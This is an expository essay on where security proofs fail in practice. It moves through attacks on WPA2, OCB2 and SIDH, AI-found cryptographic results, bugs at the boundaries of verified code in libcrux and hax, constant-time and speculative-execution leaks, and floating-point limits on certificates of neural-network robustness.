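In WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, a device and an access point that already share a secret exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues proved in the symbolic model that the two sides of this handshake authenticate each other and that the key stays secret.

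Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced the KRACK attacks on WPA2 in 2017. WPA2 encrypts each packet using a key and a packet number, and it is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key. Because messages can get lost, the standard allows an access point to resend part of the handshake. An attacker could exploit this to make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The device would then reset its packet numbers and reuse them, which could allow the attacker to decrypt traffic.

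Both properties proved in 2005 still held during the attack, as Vanhoef and Piessens themselves pointed out. Nobody learned the key, and the two sides had authenticated each other correctly. The false assumption was that a secret, authenticated key would be enough to protect the traffic. The device must also install the key only once, but the 2005 model ended when the two sides agreed on the key and did not describe installation.

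Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a broader analysis in 2020. Their Tamarin model includes repeated messages, key installation, packet numbers and encrypted traffic, and lets the attacker exploit any packet number that a device reuses. They proved that WPA2 with the recommended patches resists attacks of this kind. Repairing the proof therefore required both a larger model and a new goal, the secrecy of the traffic.

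### An error in the proof of OCB2

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, so it should prevent forgery as well as keep messages secret. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof in the computational model that it is secure if the underlying block cipher is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a 2009 standard. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages, and within weeks other researchers extended the attack to decrypt messages. The attacks work with any block cipher, however strong.

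Rogaway's security theorem for OCB2 was false. The proof treats OCB2 as built from a component that can work in two ways. The component is secure as long as it is never used in both ways with the same setting, and OCB2 breaks that rule when it processes the last block of a message. The rule was already known, but for fourteen years nobody noticed that OCB2 did not follow it.

The model did not need revising because the error was not in it. The researchers showed that a small change to the last step makes the proof work. ISO removed OCB2 from its standard. Two closely related methods, OCB1 and OCB3, do not have the flaw.

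A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step. Machine-checked proofs are best at preventing this kind of failure, but a person must still check that the theorem expresses what people care about. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes this point about recent AI-generated proofs, which it calls "highly sensitive" to how the theorem is formulated. The 2005 WPA2 theorem was true, so machine-checking its proof would not have prevented KRACK.

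### SIDH and its hardness assumption

In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced SIDH, a key exchange method intended to resist quantum computers. It relies on the difficulty of finding a secret isogeny, which is a map between elliptic curves, when the two curves are known. They proved its security by a reduction in the computational model, in which an attack on the key exchange could be used to solve a problem they assumed to be hard.

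In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an efficient way to recover the secret in SIDH. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, was then a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new standards. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop.

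To make the SIDH key exchange work, users had to publish where their secret isogeny sends certain points, as well as the resulting curve. The proof assumed that the isogeny was still hard to find with this extra information, but Castryck and Decru used those points to find it. Their attack defeated this specific assumption without solving the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. Cryptographers had no better model to move to, so they abandoned SIDH and continued to study isogeny schemes that do not publish those points.

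An attack can also weaken an assumption without refuting it. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had been through two years of expert review when an AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain infeasible to recover, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the security its designers had intended. This difference would not show up in a proof that refers only to polynomial and exponential time.

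### Hardness assumptions in 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in "the underlying mathematics" and have always existed, but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Their description suggests a false hardness assumption, as with SIDH, but outsiders cannot yet confirm this or tell which security proofs depend on that assumption.

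A second set of results, which Anthropic and OpenAI describe as unrelated, concerns the post-quantum standards. Several of these standards rely on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices in time n^O(log n), far less than exponential, where n measures the size of each structured part. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concludes that the attack is much slower than older ones against the standards. Breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add more parts when users need more security.

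An asymptotic attack, like an asymptotic guarantee, may therefore mean little at the sizes people use. CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

Two hypotheses from the theory of algorithms were also refuted in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a simple method solves it in about n² steps. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points took about n³ steps. Researchers had long assumed that no method could improve on either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean, and Alman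 and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

The practical gain is very small. For a list of a trillion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would cut the number of steps by about 2%, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Deployed cryptography does not depend on either hypothesis, though theorists have designed some cryptography around assumptions of this kind, including the one-way functions and public-key encryption listed in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026).

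The case is still instructive because researchers had relied on the hypotheses to prove hundreds of problems hard. They had shown that a fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest routes. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found a fast method for one of them, a problem about triangles in networks that many specialists had considered reliably hard. The existing reductions then turned it into faster methods for 3SUM, shortest routes and many other problems. Cryptographic reductions work the same way, so a successful attack on one scheme can remove the support for every other scheme that relies on the same problem.

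*Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) points out that the reductions from 3SUM "of course remain correct" but no longer provide evidence that anything is hard. For many geometry problems, almost the same proofs work with a different hypothesis, so the conclusion can survive the loss of the original assumption. A cryptographic scheme can also remain secure after its assumption fails, because most reductions show only that breaking the scheme would solve the problem assumed to be hard, not that solving the problem would break the scheme.

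Researchers refuted another well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in the same month. It states, roughly, that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute the hypothesis and its stronger version. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to ordinary exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that would fit in a computer. CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation, but these attacks run only slightly faster than exponential time.

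Shafi Goldwasser, who helped lay the foundations of the computational model and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, responded to the lattice findings and the government warnings that followed the private disclosures. She argued that confidence in cryptography should rest on its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt, not on the absence of attacks (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Her argument fits hardness assumptions well, since researchers cannot prove them and must rely on failed attempts to break them. HAWK shows that this evidence can be weak when the people making the attempts have worse tools than the next attacker.

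### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who later reviewed the record of random-oracle proofs, criticised the whole method of proving security by reduction in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, published in a journal in 2007. They objected to the name because a reduction proves only that a scheme is secure if certain assumptions hold. They also argued that many reductions are too loose to guarantee anything at the key lengths people use, that definitions of security can miss the attacks that matter, and that published proofs contain errors because few people read them carefully. One of their main examples was OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Victor Shoup found a gap in its 1994 proof seven years later.

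Oded Goldreich replied in the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that rigorous definitions and proofs are essential to the field and that the criticism misunderstood them. Jonathan Katz also defended the method in a letter answering a magazine article by Koblitz. On this view, researchers should respond to a faulty proof by checking proofs more carefully, and to an attack that a definition missed by finding a better definition.

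The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what to conclude from them. Koblitz and Menezes were right that a proof can give false confidence, and the promise to SSH programmers in 2005 is a good example of the language they objected to. But explicit proofs also made the failures easier to understand. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson could identify the features missing from the SSH model because Bellare and his colleagues had written the model down. This benefit depends on complete descriptions, and the assumption behind Terrapin went unnoticed partly because the relevant paper had left out the details.

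Jean Paul Degabriele, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson took a middle position in *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011). They valued proofs but thought that theorists needed to pay more attention to standards and to how programmers implement them. Protocols can be open to attacks that an existing analysis doesn't cover, and the remedy is to extend the analysis, as Paterson and Watson had done for SSH. This is the most convincing of the three positions, but its limits later became clear with SSH, where a model built to include known attacks and checked against real software still contained a false assumption about a counter.

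Case histories can't show how often proofs fail, because they leave out the proofs that have held. Researchers rarely publish a paper just to report that a protocol is still secure. Case histories also leave out weak designs that were abandoned because nobody could prove them secure. To compare proved protocols with unproved ones, researchers would need to know how many of each were deployed, for how long, and how hard people tried to attack them. SSH, TLS and WPA2 are among the most heavily studied protocols, so they may have produced more failures because more people looked. Other proofs may seem to have held only because nobody has seriously tried to break the protocols they cover.

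### TLS 1.3, analysed during its design

Most of these proofs came after the protocols were designed, when changing one meant changing software all over the world. The researchers who found the Terrapin attack had to notify 33 vendors. By contrast, the engineers who designed TLS 1.3 between 2014 and 2018 worked with cryptographers from early on. Several groups analysed successive drafts with symbolic tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif, and with proofs in the computational model.

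Analyzing drafts of TLS 1.3 exposed some flaws before anyone depended on the protocol. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to show that a proposed way for users to identify themselves would have let an attacker impersonate them, and the designers changed it. According to Bäumer and colleagues, Cédric Fournet, writing for the miTLS research project, warned in 2015 that an attacker could manipulate packet numbers in a draft and delete messages from the start of a connection, the same type of attack as Terrapin on SSH. The attack was only theoretical, because the handshake would probably have failed, but the designers went back to resetting the numbers to zero whenever new keys come into use. Researchers know of no such attack on the finished protocol. SSH, which never reset its numbers, kept the flaw for another eight years.

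The designers of TLS 1.3 also knew about the attacks on earlier versions and could remove old features such as CBC, so its security is not due to the early proofs alone. In 2019, less than a year after the standard was published, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack they called Selfie, which those proofs had not ruled out. When two devices share a key in advance and either can start a connection, an attacker can make one device connect to itself and treat the connection as one with the other device. The existing proofs had assumed that each device always plays the same role with a given key, but the standard did not require that.

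## Proofs about code: verified libraries, their bugs and side channels

The proofs of TLS 1.3 cover the protocol's design, but a programmer can implement a secure design incorrectly. To cover the program too, researchers must define security for source code and then connect the code to a model that their tools can analyse.

### From C source to a computational guarantee

*Extracting and Verifying Cryptographic Models from C Protocol Code by Symbolic Execution* (Aizatulin, Gordon and Jürjens, 2011) uses a chain of theorems to obtain a computational guarantee via the symbolic model. Their CryptoVerif method for C programs followed a year later.

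In this method, programmers mark important moments in the code as events, such as "B accepts message x". A security goal is a condition on the sequence of events, for example that B accepts only messages that A has sent. For a system S, a goal G and a limit t, insec(S, G, t) is the highest probability with which an attacker of size and running time at most t can make S violate G. The definition applies to both C programs and abstract models, so one can compare the two.

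The method has four steps:

1. A compiler translates the C program into a simple instruction language without loops.
2. A second tool runs these instructions on symbols, as in the CryptoVerif method, and records the result.
3. A third tool replaces operations on strings, such as joining two fields, with symbolic pairing and unpairing.
4. ProVerif searches the resulting model for attacks.

Suppose a program reads a message x₁ into a buffer, computes its MAC with the key k, then reads another 20 bytes x₂ and compares them with the MAC. After step 2, the model contains only the test mac(k, x₁) = x₂, without the buffer or pointers. The tool must also prove that every write fits inside the buffer. Here that proof depends on an earlier check that the message is at most 1,000 bytes long, because adding to a huge length could cause an overflow.

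Three theorems connect the C program to the final guarantee. Theorem 1 covers step 2. Suppose the tool extracts models M₁, …, Mₙ from programs P₁, …, Pₙ, and let E describe everything around them, including who holds which keys. Then for every goal G and limit t,

insec(E[P₁, …, Pₙ], G, t) ≤ insec(E[M₁, …, Mₙ], G, p(t)).

Any attack on the programs therefore works against the models too, if the attacker gets somewhat more time, p(t). The polynomial p must be the same for all programs and all computers. Otherwise p(t) could be long enough for the attacker to try every possible state of the computer's memory, and the bound would be worthless.

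Theorem 2 gives a bound of the same form for step 3. It requires the program's string operations to have the algebraic properties of pairing and unpairing, so that taking a message apart returns the fields that went into it.

Theorem 3 is the CoSP soundness theorem of Backes, Hofheinz and Unruh. If ProVerif proves the goal and the protocol meets the theorem's conditions on encryption and key handling, an attacker's chance of success is negligible.

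The first two theorems hold at the key length the program uses, but the third is asymptotic, so the chain gives no numerical security bound for the program.

Users of the method must trust without proof the translation in step 1 and the cryptographic code, which the tool replaces with hand-written descriptions of more than 80 OpenSSL functions. The 2011 tool also skipped some memory checks that the theorem requires and assumed that no integer overflows.

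Aizatulin and colleagues tried the tool on five programs, and each took 15 seconds or less:

| Program | Lines of C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple message authentication | about 250 | Proved in the symbolic model |
| Remote procedure call | about 600 | Proved in the symbolic model |
| Needham–Schroeder–Lowe | about 450 | Proved in the computational model |
| Similar protocol from an earlier verification project | about 600 | Flaw found |
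| Smart electricity meter | about 1,000 | Flaws found |

The meter program encrypted only one byte of each four-byte reading and sent the other three in the clear. Other researchers had already verified the same protocol in a different programming language, so the mistake came in with the C version. The fourth program did not check that enough bytes had arrived, so it could treat old memory contents as part of a message. An earlier tool had verified that program, but only for secrecy, which the flaw does not affect.

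Only the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe program met the conditions of the soundness theorem, and the researchers had written it for that purpose. Aizatulin (2015) reports in *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* that the theorem still applied to only one of six examples. CryptoVerif, which needs no soundness theorem, could handle protocols with XOR, Diffie–Hellman and authenticated encryption, and the corrected meter program passed without further changes. Aizatulin adds that even the later method could not express the 2009 attack on SSH, which depends on the program waiting in a loop for more data.

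### What a verified library proves

Verified cryptographic libraries supply proofs for the routines that this method assumes are correct. Their developers usually prove memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside, and functional correctness, which means that it computes the same results as a mathematical specification of the algorithm. Neither property shows that the algorithm itself is secure; that still depends on a reduction and a hardness assumption.

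HACL* is one of the most widely used of these libraries, with code in Firefox and Linux. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote most of it in F*, a language that lets programmers state what a function must return and uses an automatic solver to check the claim. The KaRaMeL compiler turns the F* code into C.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of the developers of HACL*, reports its size and bug record in a blog post, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). The library consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from 245,000 lines of verified F*, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C "stubs" that adapt it to different platforms. In nine years of use, the developers twice found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, for instance in code that handles byte order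 on different processors. Bhargavan does not say how many stub bugs there were, so their rate can't be calculated, but the stubs are only about 1% of the C code.

The proofs do not extend unconditionally to the program that runs. Users must also trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and any system libraries.

Bhargavan co-founded Cryspen, a company that develops a newer library called libcrux. It is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. This saves a great deal of work, since Bhargavan estimates in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that 90% of the effort of verifying C and assembly goes into memory safety. Cryspen's programmers write new algorithms directly in Rust, and a tool called hax translates the code into F* for checking. These algorithms include two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The company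 also reuses HACL* code in libcrux and adds unverified Rust code around it.

### The bugs in libcrux

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs, and describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security firm Symbolic Software, uses the term *verification boundary* for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that users must trust without them.

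One of the bugs in unverified code caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, where a message counter could return to zero and make the program reuse a nonce. A third was in the ML-DSA code that checks signatures. The numbers in a valid signature must stay below a limit, but the programmer had doubled part of the formula for that limit. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the program compared the numbers with 262,066 instead of 130,994. The encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that Cryspen had verified the low-level arithmetic of ML-DSA but not the top-level code for signing and checking signatures.

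The two companies argued mainly about the other four errors. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) had already reported a bug in unverified code, in which a fallback routine for certain processors corrupted hash values and led to wrong keys and invalid signatures. Kobeissi's first findings, published on 5 February 2026 in Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), were also about unverified code.

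Bhargavan replied on 12 February, acknowledging two bugs and writing, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He stressed that only some modules of libcrux had proofs, that the library was still in pre-release, and that unverified parts needed ordinary testing and review. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a record of the security advisory Cryspen issued that day, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the fixed problems.

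The errors in specifications and proofs came to light after that statement. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, describes three in ML-KEM, and the firm reported one in ML-DSA on 19 February:

| Part | Error |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression, specification | Rounds with the wrong constant |
| ML-KEM encryption, specification | Leaves out a step that converts a polynomial back to its ordinary form |
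| ML-KEM decoding, proof | Claims that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit |
| ML-DSA multiplication, specification | Computes x · x instead of x · y |

The first error is in the specification's formula for decompression, and it is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM compresses a number to d bits, then decompresses it by multiplying by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The correct formula multiplies by 3,329, adds half of 2ᵈ, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for compression. With d = 1, it decompresses 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software exaggerated slightly when it wrote that the specification was wrong on every input, because the two formulas agree on about two-thirds of inputs, including 0, when d = 11.

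These errors survived because F* had not checked the relevant proofs. A developer can *admit* a module, which tells F* to accept its proofs without checking them. Cryspen's default settings admitted the modules in which F* would have caught the three ML-KEM errors, partly because some were slow to check. Yet the company's table of results listed the decoding module as fully verified.

The multiplication error had a different cause. Cryspen had hidden the faulty definition from the solver, which used only a list of assumed facts about multiplication. Those facts are correct for ordinary multiplication, so the error may never have allowed incorrect code to pass verification. But they contradict the definition, and contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything.

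The later findings do not refute Bhargavan's statement if it refers only to running code whose proofs F* had checked. In the two ML-KEM specification errors, for example, the Rust program was right and the specification was wrong. However, Bhargavan had counted specification errors as bugs when describing HACL*, and by that standard libcrux had bugs too. The documentation was also wrong about which proofs F* had checked, so users could not easily tell which code had been verified.

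Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA signature-checking bugs on 4 March and credited their discoverer. The only later comment from Bhargavan is second-hand. According to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, Bhargavan told The Register that month, "we did not do great with these advisories." Kobeissi has a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May. This is a reason to discount the firm's harsher language more than its findings, because anyone can check the errors in the public source code.

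Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library. Both projects had the same types of failure at the verification boundary, but they differed in how well they documented what they had proved, whether they ran the proofs automatically whenever the code changed, and how clearly they told users about the limits.

### The translation from Rust to F*

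Even a fully checked proof about libcrux depends on hax. If hax changes a program's meaning during translation, the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examines this translation, which consists of 35 successive transformations. Nobody has proved that they preserve meaning. Kobeissi wrote five small programs that compile, pass ordinary tests and translate without warnings but have a security property that the F* proof does not cover.

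Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) explains the gaps behind them:

- In a test build, Rust stops the program when an addition overflows. In a release build, the result silently wraps around. The F* version describes only the test build.
- The supporting library assumes 113 basic operations instead of defining them. For rotating the bits of a number, it gives the type of the result but not its value.
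- Programmers can insert assumptions that F* accepts without proof. A false one can make every later claim in the function provable.
- Unless the programmer explains why a "while" loop must end, hax generates a condition equivalent to 0 < 0, and F* can prove nothing useful about the loop.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A reviewer can search the source code for inserted assumptions. If the specification used the same undefined rotation function with the right amount, a wrong amount in the code would not be hidden, because F* could not prove the two equal. An impossible condition on a loop should make the proof fail, which is safe, but it becomes dangerous when developers respond by admitting the module, as Symbolic Software says they do in practice. The difference between test and release builds is the most troubling, because the F* proof can be complete and correct while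 the released program does something the proof does not cover.

F* fully accepted three of the five programs. None of the five came from a deployed product, so they show only what hax can miss. Symbolic Software agrees that hax provides real verification for code with fixed-length loops and precise specifications, and calls the problem with "while" loops a one-line fix. Other gaps are harder to fix. For example, hax ignores the clean-up code that Rust runs when a program has finished with a value, which programmers often use to erase keys from memory. Bhargavan had listed hax among the things users must trust, and Kobeissi's examples show specific ways it can fail.

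### Two earlier bug studies

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) had found this pattern outside cryptography. The researchers reviewed and tested three verified systems that coordinate several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the rest of the system, mostly where verified code met unverified code. None was in the verified distributed protocols. The researchers also built a tool to test the places where the two kinds of code met, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

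Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed randomly generated programs to compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 bugs in three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. The researchers found errors in CompCert's unverified parts, but none in its verified optimisation stages after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation stages. This is unusually good evidence for verification, because they applied the same test to verified and unverified compilers.

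### Proofs about machine code

A proof about machine code, the instructions a processor executes, doesn't require trusting the compiler. Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most software, but in 2026 AI systems greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

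*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, connects symbolic and computational proofs of Signal's complete protocol to the machine code of libsignal, its reference implementation. It proves, among other things, that the two sides authenticate each other and that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker steals its keys. This is the same kind of chain as the 2011 one for C programs, but it starts from machine code and covers a widely used protocol.

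Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, all checked by the proof assistant Lean. People don't need to read the proofs, but they must still check by hand the roughly 26,000 trusted lines that describe the processor and state what is to be proved, about one for every 250 lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers verified a small program built around one-to-one messaging, not the whole of libsignal.

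### Constant-time code

A program can satisfy all of these functional proofs and still reveal a key through its running time. Ruling that out takes a leakage model, and the standard goal is *constant-time* code. For any public input p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂, the program must satisfy

leak(p, s₁) = leak(p, s₂),

where leak is everything the model lets the attacker observe. The name is slightly misleading, since the running time may still depend on public facts such as the length of a message.

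Whether a program passes depends on the leakage model. Barthe notes that some researchers add arithmetic instructions whose running time depends on their inputs to the usual branches and memory addresses. In 2023, Cryspen's researchers found that the public reference code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, divided a secret number by a constant. The running time of division varies on some processors, so the code could leak even though no branch or memory address depended on the secret.

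Later attacks have forced researchers to enlarge the list several times:

| Leakage model | What the attacker observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Basic constant-time | Branches and memory addresses | Slow instructions such as division |
| With variable-time arithmetic | Also the inputs, or input sizes, of those instructions | Work the processor does on a wrong guess |
| Speculative constant-time | Also branches and addresses reached on a wrong guess | Effects of the data values themselves |

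### Why a correct compiler can leak a secret

Constant-time source code does not guarantee a constant-time program. Suppose a programmer wants to choose between x and y according to a secret bit, without a branch. A common method sets m to all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and computes

y ⊕ (m ∧ (x ⊕ y)),

where ⊕ is XOR and ∧ keeps only the bits that are 1 in both inputs. The result is x or y, and the instructions are the same either way. But a compiler may recognise that the formula is just a choice and replace it with a branch, because that is faster. The compiled program still gives the right answer, and the branch now leaks the bit.

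Ordinary compiler correctness allows this because it concerns only a program's results. But adding the leaks to the definition would not be enough. Compiler correctness usually means *refinement*: everything the compiled program does is something the source program could have done. For example, a source program might be allowed to output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. A compiler could turn it into a program that outputs 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1. The source allows both outputs, so the compiler is correct, but the output now reveals the secret.

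Refinement preserves conditions on a single run, such as "B accepts only messages that A has sent". Strong secrecy is defined by comparing two runs with different secrets, and refinement does not constrain how those runs relate to each other. The C method of Aizatulin and colleagues also covers only conditions on single runs. It can prove that the attacker never obtains the whole secret, but the attacker might still learn part of it.

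Researchers must therefore prove separately that a compiler preserves constant-time code. Barthe reports machine-checked proofs of this for two compilers, a slightly modified version of CompCert and the compiler for Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography. He finds it perhaps surprising that most existing verified compilers preserved constant-time code already. Researchers later extended the Jasmin compiler to overwrite temporary data before a sensitive routine returns. With this change, the proof holds even if the attacker can read that memory afterwards.

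Cryspen has no such guarantee for libcrux and, as Bhargavan writes, relies on careful coding to reduce the risk.

The alternative is to verify assembly code directly. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM that runs as fast as unverified code and has proofs of correctness and protection against timing attacks. The library Verified Garbage (2026) does this for a much wider range of algorithms. AI systems wrote its assembly code for six processor families, along with Lean proofs that the code is correct and constant-time. Its developers must still review the specifications of the algorithms and processors by hand.

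### Speculative execution

Proofs about assembly code still assume that the processor leaks only the information listed in the leakage model. In 2018 Paul Kocher and others published the Spectre attacks, which showed that this assumption was false for most modern processors.

When a processor reaches a branch whose direction is not yet determined, it predicts the direction and continues working. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can detect this from the timing of later operations. While following a wrong prediction, the processor can also skip a safety check and read memory that the program would never read in a correct run.

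The basic leakage model covers only the path the program actually takes, so a program can be constant-time in that model and still leak secrets when the processor guesses wrong and briefly runs another path. *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (Cauligi et al., 2020) defines *speculative constant-time* to cover these leaks. The attacker in this model controls the processor's guesses and sees the branches and addresses on both wrong and right paths. The definition still requires the leaks to be the same for any two secrets.

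Programmers can meet the stronger definition by adding instructions that make the processor wait, or that blank out values computed on a wrong path. Adding these everywhere would slow a program considerably, but a proof can show where they can safely be left out. How much the proof guarantees depends on which kinds of guess its model includes, since processors guess jump targets and the results of memory operations as well as branch directions.

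### Leaks from frequency and prefetching

Some processors leak information about data values that the program never uses in a branch or an address. *Hertzbleed* (Wang et al., 2022) exploited the way processors lower their clock frequency when they use too much power. Power consumption depends partly on the data, so two runs of the same instructions on different data can take different amounts of time. The attack recovered secret keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, the scheme that Castryck and Decru broke mathematically the following month.

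*GoFetch* (Chen et al., 2024) reports another leak in Apple's M-series processors. To save time, these processors look for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetch the data at those addresses in advance. A secret value that looks like an address therefore affects the cache, even if the program only does arithmetic with it. The researchers extracted keys from constant-time implementations of four cryptographic schemes, including Kyber.

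The model could in principle include these leaks, but that would not help much. If the attacker can observe something about every value the processor handles, almost any program that computes with a secret counts as insecure. Programmers can split each secret into random parts and compute on the parts separately, but this is slow, so most software needs a stronger guarantee from the hardware.

In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri and colleagues (2021) described what such a guarantee would look like. A contract is a leakage model that the processor must respect, so that an attacker who observes the hardware learns no more than the contract allows. A proof that a processor satisfies its contract would be a soundness theorem for constant-time programs. The researchers proved that some simplified processors satisfy such contracts. Buyers of commercial chips have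 to rely on the manufacturer's description, which can leave important cases open. For example, Arm processors have a setting that is meant to keep the timing of certain instructions from depending on their data. Chen and colleagues found that this setting turned off the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2.

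## Neural network verifiers and floating-point rounding

Processors also depart from mathematics by rounding. A proof about a program that does arithmetic usually treats every number as exact, but a processor keeps only a limited number of digits. This difference can invalidate proofs about neural networks, which compute their outputs by multiplying and adding very many numbers. For one kind of neural network proof, research has now followed the same sequence as in cryptography, from a guarantee in an abstract model, to real executions that contradict it, to a soundness theorem that repairs it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides both the counterexamples and the theorem.

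### What a robustness certificate guarantees

These networks are classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Most layers then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

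In many trained networks, an unnoticeable change to an image can change the prediction. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Testing cannot rule out such examples because it covers only the changes that somebody has tried. A *robustness certificate* for an input x and a distance ε guarantees that every input within distance ε of x gets the same prediction as x.

The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, ε is often 0.3, with brightness running from 0 to 1. That allows a change of 0.3 to one pixel, or of about 0.011 to each of the 784 pixels, which is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

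Lipschitz certification is a fast way to issue certificates. The *margin* is the winning score minus the score of a rival class. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how sensitive the margin is, since moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L · d. The prediction therefore cannot change within distance ε if, for every rival class,

margin > L · ε.

If the margin is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the certificate holds. At ε = 0.5 it could fall by as much as 2.5, so the certifier would have to withhold the certificate.

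To find a suitable L, the certifier calculates the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these factors. If three layers stretch distances by factors of at most 2, 1.5 and 3, then L is 9, and inputs 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.9 apart. ReLU never increases a distance, so it can be left out of the product.

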